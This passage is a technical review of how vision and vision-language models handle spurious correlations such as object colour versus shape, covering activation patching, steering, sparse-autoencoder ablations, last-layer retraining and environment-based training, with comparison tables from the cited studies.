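Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the more familiar error of calling a blue banana yellow. They tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on the same recoloured images, and checked six written forms of each answer, whereas earlier work had checked two. In early decoding, the image's colour overtook the object's usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

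Probes recovered the colour in the image almost equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. This suggests that errors arise when the model reads out the colour information it has encoded. Among the seven smaller models, success was also unrelated to how strongly the activations distinguished a recoloured object from a normal one.

The patching test copied the activity of every token at one layer from each model's run on the ordinary yellow banana into its run on the blue banana. This changed 60–84% of the answers from the image's colour to the usual one. Patching only the text tokens changed 0–2%, and patching only the last token changed 0–1%. The image tokens alone accounted for most of the effect in every model.

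Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as causal support for their account of what determines whether the models answer from the image or from prior knowledge, but it is better evidence of where the colour information is. After the patch, the network contains activations from an image of a yellow banana, so "yellow" correctly describes that image and needn't come from prior knowledge. The evidence for a readout error comes mainly from the probes.

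Steering brought much smaller gains here than in *Pixels Versus Priors*, raising accuracy by at most 3.8 points, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2. This is partly because accuracy is measured over all 293 images, and InternVL2 had got only about 48 of them wrong. The best method corrected 14 of those errors, or 29%, and made three right answers wrong. That rate is far below the 92.5% in *Pixels Versus Priors*, but the steering vector here came from a difference between images, not between questions. Steering worked best much earlier than the layer where the image's colour overtook the usual one. In InternVL2, steering at that later layer gained at most 0.3 points.

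Lietzow and colleagues kept the recoloured image fixed and changed the question, as Golovanevsky and colleagues had done. They patched activity at the last token in five models and looked for attention heads that could switch the answer. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads had a strong effect in either direction. Ablating the heads that promoted the switch changed 68–96% of the answers based on general knowledge to the colour in the image. The same ablation changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers that were already based on the image.

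Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from prior knowledge instead. The imbalance partly reflects how they chose the heads. When they instead selected heads by comparing two images under the same question, ablation changed 1.8–40.6% of the image-based answers. The general pattern also appeared on a second set of strange images, but with only 17 to 33 usable items per model.

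Patching the last token worked for Lietzow and colleagues but failed for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues because the two studies varied different things between runs. Lietzow and colleagues changed what the question asked, which the last token can carry. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed the image, whose information was still in the image tokens at the patched layer.

The studies also differ on which answer comes first. In early decoding, the usual colour came first and the image's colour overtook it. In the patching experiments of Lietzow and colleagues, patches carrying the image-based answer took effect 3 to 19 layers before patches carrying the knowledge-based one. Patching is the better guide to what the network uses because it shows what later layers would do with a layer's activity, whereas early decoding shows which answer that activity already resembles.

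### A design for colour and shape

In a hypothetical experiment, every cube in the training data is grey, every cylinder is cyan, and spheres come in both colours. The experimenter renders two scenes that are identical except that a cube is grey in one and cyan in the other, and asks, "What shape is the object on the left?" The network answers "cube" for the grey one and "cylinder" for the cyan one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses similar pairs of simple images, but changes the shape and keeps the colour and position fixed.

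The experimenter first needs a direction for colour. Subtracting the average activity for cyan spheres from that for grey spheres, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $v$. Because all the objects are spheres, differences between cubes and cylinders can't contaminate it. The next step is to run the network on both cubes and record the activity at the object's image tokens in one layer. The experimenter then runs the cyan cube again with only the colour part replaced:

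$$h' = h_{\text{cyan}} + v\,v^\top(h_{\text{grey}} - h_{\text{cyan}}).$$

Finally, the experimenter repeats the procedure with a grey and a cyan cylinder.

The shape score is the score for "cube" minus the score for "cylinder", so a positive value means "cube". The shape value is 1 for cubes and −1 for cylinders, and the colour value is 1 for grey objects and −1 for cyan ones. A misreading readout can be represented by a shape score equal to the shape value plus three times the colour value. For a suppressed attribute, the score is three times the colour value, and shape is missing. For a mixed feature, the score is 4 if a feature that responds only to grey cubes is active and −2 if it isn't.

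| Condition | Grey cube | Cyan cube | Cyan cube, patched | Cyan cylinder | Cyan cylinder, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading readout | 4 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Suppressed shape | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Mixed feature | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the fault is in the readout, the patch changes the answer for the cyan cube to "cube" and restores the full score. It also makes the network answer "cube" for the cylinder, but with a lower score, because the cylinder's shape still counts against that answer. If shape has been suppressed, the patched cube and cylinder get the same score, because the answer depends only on colour. A network that identified shape correctly would answer "cube" for the cyan cube before the patch, and the patch would have no effect.

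The patch fails to correct the answer in the mixed case because the network has already combined colour and shape in another feature, which $v$ doesn't include. The same patch would work at an earlier layer, before the network computes that feature, so repeating the test layer by layer can show where the mixing happens. The patch could also stop working because the information has moved to other tokens. To check this, the experimenter patches the object's whole activity at the same layer. If that corrects the answer and the colour patch doesn't, mixing is the better explanation.

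Some versions of the three conditions would still give similar results. A mixed feature that simply adds colour and shape would also vary among the spheres, so $v$ would include it and the result would resemble that of a misreading readout. A readout that gave shape no weight would resemble suppression, and only a balanced probe could distinguish the two. In a real network, the scores would fall between these extremes, so the experimenter should compare them with the effect of patching random directions.

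Patching colour makes more sense than patching shape in such a test. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) used steering to replace an object's colour vector with another in photographs, with vectors taken from artificial images. The success of a similar experiment with shape depended strongly on which shapes were used, so a single direction for shape would be less reliable.

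### Artefacts in edited images

An answer may change because the edit left visible traces rather than because of the attribute. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by showing three people 4,960 edited items, drawn from those on which at least one system had changed its answer. For 91.3% of the items, all three agreed that the original answer was still right. The area of the removed object made little difference. In the system without attention, right answers became wrong about 7% of the time for the smallest objects and 8.7% for the largest.

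These checks make bad edits an unlikely explanation for most of the changes, but a network may respond to traces of editing that people miss. A stronger control would be to have the generative network refill a patch of empty background of the same size.

An image editor can also introduce correlations. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a method that added dark patches to the chins of some women when it made their faces look older, because age and beards were correlated among the men in the data. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided image editors infer relationships from correlations in their training data, so even a small edit can cause other changes. An editor asked for a green banana might also give it the shape of an unripe one. Changing only the hue inside an outline, as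 in *Pixels Versus Priors*, mostly avoids this, and rendering a new scene avoids it almost entirely.

### Activity the network never produces

A patched network may be in a state that no image would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose normal activity fills a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt 2$ from the origin. They also found unusual activity after three common kinds of intervention, including edits based on average differences and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders.

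Grant and colleagues argue that such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. The departure is misleading if it activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use and that happens to give the expected answer. In the colour design, the activity for a real grey cube provides a reference for comparison. In the mixed case, the patched activity combines the colour grey with an inactive "grey cube" feature, a combination that a real grey cube would never produce, so later layers might not respond as the table predicts.

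Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect misleading successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off shows exactly which interventions depended on them. The distance between the patched activity and its nearest normal neighbours didn't help detect misleading successes. In a pronoun task, it identified them less well than chance in every model.

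A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each neuron's activation in those layers within its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test detected most misleading successes when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was abnormal.

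In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. That method searches for a direction that changes the answer, and Liu and Chen deliberately kept it away from the directions most likely to be genuine. Searches of this kind also tended to find the planted pathways. A colour direction calculated from spheres should carry less risk, because it isn't optimised to change the shape answer. But these results come from text models, so the rates can't be used as estimates for VQA.

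### Ablations with different autoencoders

Autoencoders trained on the same network activations may divide them into different features, so the result of removing a "cube" feature to test whether the network uses shape may depend on which autoencoder is used. Li (2026) tested how much this matters in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained five autoencoders from different random starts in each of three settings and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

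Only 12% of the matched pairs passed for a middle layer of DINOv2, compared with 41% for a late layer of SigLIP and 70% for a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement was not accidental. Pairs with similar directions could still fail, because two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Researchers can check a pair with little compute by comparing what the two features add to the edited layer, which correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs.

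In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features that rarely reappeared across autoencoders had little effect when removed. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their being active less often, still did less damage. The unstable features also lay in a subspace of the activations that did reappear, so different autoencoders seem to divide the same subspace differently. Removing the whole subspace should therefore give more consistent results than removing one feature.

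The effect of removing a feature can depend on the autoencoder's training recipe as well as its random start. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word in language models, and compared different families of autoencoders on the same model. With two of the families, removing such a feature did lasting damage to the model's prediction of the word. With a third, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. If removing one "cube" feature leaves a VQA network's shape answers unchanged, the experimenter would need to repeat the test with other autoencoders, or remove a group of related features, before concluding that the network doesn't use shape.

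## Retraining experiments

Retraining can locate a fault as well as repair it. If a network classifies every cyan cube as a cylinder, an experimenter can keep its features fixed, fit a new readout on data in which colour and shape are unrelated, and test the network on cyan cubes again. If it now gets them right, shape was available in the features and the error came from the old readout. If it still gets them wrong, training has probably suppressed shape, or mixed it with colour in a way that the new readout can't undo.

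Most of these experiments again use image classifiers and not VQA systems.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of such a classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top h(x) + b$. Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network normally on correlated data, then discard $w$ and $b$ and fit new values by logistic regression. For this step they use a small set of new images, with equal numbers for each combination of label and spurious attribute. For the waterbird photographs, they fit 2,048 weights to about 500 images, so they add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

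The table shows worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious attribute. For comparison, group DRO trains the whole network to reduce its error on the worst group, and requires group annotations for every training example.

| Task | Spurious attribute | Original readout (%) | New readout (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
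| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The new readout did about as well as group DRO on three of the four tasks. Much of the original error therefore came from how the original readout used the features. Accuracy with the original readout is also a poor measure of what the features contain. With stronger weight decay, one bird network scored only 24.1% on its worst group, but 88.0% after its readout was refitted.

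Refitting lowered average accuracy on data like the training set, from 98.1% to 94.2% for birds. The linear example from Funke and colleagues helps explain the drop. In that example, a second noisy measurement improves an estimate only while the correlation holds, so refitting on uncorrelated data would remove that measurement from the estimate. The measurements never mixed the attributes, and the original readout was the best one for the training data.

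A successful refit, like a successful probe, doesn't rule out mixed features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence that the features in the bird networks were largely separate. The score for a bird on a background was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) examines what group DRO changes inside a network. On the bird photographs, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. Refitting both readouts on balanced data changed the scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. On all six datasets, special training methods gained at most one or two points over ordinary training once both had new readouts. Their advantage had therefore come mostly from a better readout rather than better features.

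Chest X-rays were an exception, as refitting often failed to improve the network. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the network's readout already weighted the features correctly. But refitting would also fail if the features lacked the necessary information, so this result alone doesn't show whether the readout was sound or the attribute was suppressed.

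### Pretrained and freshly trained networks

These successes seem to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, in which training on correlated attributes made shape or texture harder to recover. Pretraining may explain the difference. Hermann and Lampinen's networks started from random weights, whereas the bird and hair networks had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much pretraining mattered by refitting the readout on three kinds of features.

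| Features | Birds, worst group (%) | Hair, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretrained only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the task from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |

For birds, pretraining explains most of the success. Features from pretraining alone gave 88.7% accuracy, while features learned only from the correlated photographs gave little more than the 50% expected from guessing. When Izmailov and colleagues used a larger network and more pretraining data, training on the bird photographs raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Many of the same bird species were already classes in the pretraining data. The researchers advise against using this dataset as the main test of how well a network learns features.

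The bird experiments therefore show that training on correlated data left existing features largely intact. They provide much less evidence that a network can learn such features from correlated data.

The hair results do provide such evidence, since refitting raised the score of the randomly initialized network from 39.8% to 85.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the small number of bird photographs, fewer than 5,000. Pretraining is therefore only part of the explanation.

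### How the strength of the correlation matters

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to sort coloured digits into five classes, and varied how often the digits in each class had that class's usual colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, the network scored 94.5% on its worst group.

| Digits in their class's usual colour (%) | Original readout (%) | New readout (%) |
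|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

When 95% of the digits had their usual colour, the original readout scored 54 points below the uncorrelated network and the new readout only 3 points below it, so almost all of the loss came from how the original readout used the features. With a perfect correlation, the new readout still scored 17 points below, which suggests that the digit's shape had become harder to recover. One network can have both faults, and how much each contributes depends on the data.

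Even the 77.3% doesn't prove that the network learned anything about shape from the perfectly correlated digits, because features learned for one task can help with another. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a simple digit above a second picture. They trained a network on the simple digits alone, then fitted a new readout to classify the second picture. The new readout scored about 92% on other digits and on clothing, and 61.4% on cars and trucks.

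When they instead trained networks on both pictures with a perfect correlation, the refitted readout did no better than this control on clothing or vehicles. The vehicle result agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks relied entirely on the digit. With a correlation of 99%, the readout beat the control on all three kinds of picture and nearly matched a network trained on the second picture alone.

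Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give a theoretical reason for this pattern. They train small networks on lists of ones and minus ones in which a simple spurious feature matches a more complex reliable one in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. Suppose that the network has learned the spurious feature and predicts from it with the best possible confidence. With cross-entropy, matching examples then have an influence of $1-\lambda$ on the weights, and conflicting ones have an influence of $\lambda$. The average influence is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with 0.5 when the spurious feature is uninformative, so the training signal for the reliable feature is multiplied by

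$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

This factor is 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.9$, 0.04 at 0.99 and zero at 1. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the reliable feature completely, even at 0.99, when given unlimited fresh examples. The delay was more harmful when data was limited. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a hard feature became unrecoverable at a correlation below 100%, but they used only 256 lists, so the small training set may explain that result.

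In the same study, the neurons divided into two groups, one for each feature, and the spurious group remained after the network had learned the reliable feature. Refitting worked by reducing the weights on the spurious group. But the two features in this data depend on different inputs, so the results provide little evidence about attributes that occupy the same part of an image. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that features may not be so separate in real data.

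Another theoretical study, *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), reaches a less favourable result. It finds that a two-layer image network quickly learns the spurious feature, while the part of its weights that detects the reliable feature hardly changes from its starting value. A new readout for such a network would therefore get little more information about the reliable feature than random weights provide.

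### Neurons that respond to both attributes

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into some of the photographs of malignant lesions to make a balanced set.

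| Lesion | Original readout (%) | New readout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Worst-group accuracy improved, but these figures are weak evidence that the network stopped relying on patches. The original readout was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so patches can't explain most of its errors on them. A more likely cause is that the training set had about 7.5 benign lesions for every malignant one. Refitting on equal numbers of each would make the readout output "malignant" more often, which would also explain why accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17 points.

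After refitting, the network did better on images with a patch than on images without one, for both benign and malignant lesions. Real patches appeared only on benign lesions and pasted ones only on malignant lesions, so the new readout may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, which would be a new shortcut introduced by the balanced set.

Le and colleagues then examined individual neurons. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch, as expected if the network had learned the two separately. A third kind responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. Refitting set 96% of the weights to zero but kept some of these mixed neurons.

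Mixed neurons are the clearest sign in these experiments of a fault that remains after refitting. They don't necessarily cause errors, because the readout can use one neuron to offset another. The evidence comes from activation maps of selected images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

### Recovery on new combinations

In most of these experiments, the balanced set contains every combination that later appears in the test. For example, the new readout is trained on waterbirds on land before it is tested on them. Its success shows that the features distinguish the birds in that setting, but not that the readout would work for a combination missing from the balanced set. Uselis and colleagues found that a probe trained on balanced data can be almost perfect while a readout trained on fewer combinations fails on the combinations left out of its training.

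The closest test of new combinations varied the backgrounds of images. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on photographs of objects in front of randomly chosen backgrounds. Accuracy also improved when the backgrounds were paintings, which the refitting data had not included, so the refitted layer relied less on backgrounds in general. Separating an object from its background is easier than separating colour from shape, because the object and background occupy different parts of the image.

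Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with shape and texture comes closer, since both belong to the same object. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting the last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced by painting styles raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%. Refitting produced only about a fifth of the increase from full training, so most of the preference for texture seems to come from the features. However, shape can still be partly decoded from standard ImageNet networks.

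Whether a network loses an attribute or misreads it therefore depends on the training and the data. Misreading is the main fault when the network is pretrained, when it is trained on many conflicting examples, or when the two attributes come from different parts of the image. The network is more likely to lose the reliable attribute as the correlation approaches 100%, especially if that attribute is hard to learn.

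### The same test in VQA

There seems to be no published direct equivalent for VQA, in which only the last layer is refitted on balanced data. Fine-tuning PG+EE on CoGenT's Condition B comes close, but only the first image-processing stage stayed fixed. Methods designed for VQA-CP usually retrain the whole system. *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) attributes the gain from one of them, LMH, mainly to penalising the most common training answers, which makes the answer classifier more balanced. This change in the readout needn't involve better visual features.

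An experimenter could run the missing test on a network trained on Condition A. The balanced set would contain new scenes with cubes and cylinders in most of the eight colours, and the test would use the remaining colours. Repeating the procedure from different layers would show where shape stops being recoverable. The layer matters most in a multimodal language model, where the last layer only converts the final activations into scores for the next token. If shape is missing there, an earlier part of the language model may have discarded it after the vision encoder represented it correctly.

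### Training on several environments

Besides balancing the data, researchers can discourage a network from using a correlation by dividing the training data into subsets, called environments, in which the correlation has different strengths. Suppose that colour and shape each take the value 1 or −1, and that their correlation is 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another. To minimise squared error, a readout that predicts shape from colour alone needs a weight of 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while a readout that uses the shape feature needs a weight of 1 in both. Requiring the same weights in every environment therefore favours the shape feature.

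Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2021), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, applied this idea to VQA. All environments share one feature extractor $f$, but each has its own linear readout $W_e$. Training minimises

$$\sum_e \sum_{(x,y)\in T_e} L\big(W_e f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e(W_e),$$

where $T_e$ is the data in environment $e$ and the last term penalises differences between the readouts. For testing, they average the readouts.

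On VQA-CP, they distributed 65 question types among 15 environments. The table omits yes-or-no and number questions because their scores on VQA-CP are unreliable.

| Training | Held-out training questions (%) | Shifted test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 43.3 |
| Random environments | 53.3 | 43.5 |
| Environments from clusters of similar questions | 54.1 | 46.4 |
| Environments from question types | 53.9 | 47.6 |
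| Environments without the penalty | 40.8 | 39.1 |

Dividing the data into random environments barely helped, so the gain came from how the data was divided and not from training several readouts. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by less than a point. Teney and colleagues also chose their settings on held-out training data, which avoids a common flaw in work on VQA-CP.

The benefits elsewhere were smaller. On GQA, putting different wordings of the same question in different environments helped when training data was scarce, but not with the full dataset. Treating the VQA v2 and Visual Genome datasets as two environments raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.3% to 63.8%, but lowered it on Visual Genome from 61.2% to 60.5%.

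The method aims to make the shared features more stable, but these scores don't show that it did, because the penalty also changes the readout and Teney and colleagues did not probe the features. As the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues suggests, one could check this by using the same balanced data to refit the readouts of both the ordinary network and the one trained on environments. If the gap disappeared, that would mean the two networks' features were equally good.

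The environments for VQA-CP also varied the link between question and answer, not a link between two visual attributes. Dividing CoGenT's Condition A in the same way would not be enough to separate colour from shape. Condition A contains no cyan cubes, so the palette rule for cubes and cylinders would hold in every environment, and the method would treat that rule as reliable.

### Retraining multimodal models

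*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) retrains multimodal models while keeping the vision encoder fixed. It changes only the connector and a small set of weights added to the language model. The aim is to stop models from reporting an object because its usual surroundings are present. One version selects images that show the object with few of its usual surroundings, and others that show the surroundings without the object. In its simplest form, training minimises

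$$-\log p(y_r) + \lambda \log p(y_f),$$

where $y_r$ is the correct answer for an image of the first kind and $y_f$ is the unwanted answer for one of the second. The models then reported fewer absent objects, and in most tests their overall performance stayed the same or improved.

The encoder didn't change, so the improvement can't have come from new encoder features, and at least part of the fault lay in the later stages. A model can also report fewer absent objects by answering "no" more often. Stable overall performance makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but measuring accuracy on objects that are present would test this more directly.

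Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether retraining on some spurious correlations helps with others. They selected 124 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, apparently because of a misleading feature, such as ski poles carried by someone walking. For each question, they generated ten more images with the same feature. They fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on the original images for the rest.

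| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary (%) | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading (%) | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Both | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. Because roughly a thousand images produced such a large gain, the models plausibly already represented much of what they needed to answer correctly.

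The drop in performance on ordinary questions suggests another explanation for the gain on misleading images. Every generated image in the fine-tuning set contained a feature associated with a wrong answer, so a model could improve by learning to reject its initial top answer. That strategy would work on new misleading images and fail on ordinary ones, much as blocking a network's top answer raised its score on VQA-CP. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data reduced both the drop and the gain. A fairer test would pair each misleading image with one in which the same feature is associated with the right answer, so that rejecting the top answer would not help on average.
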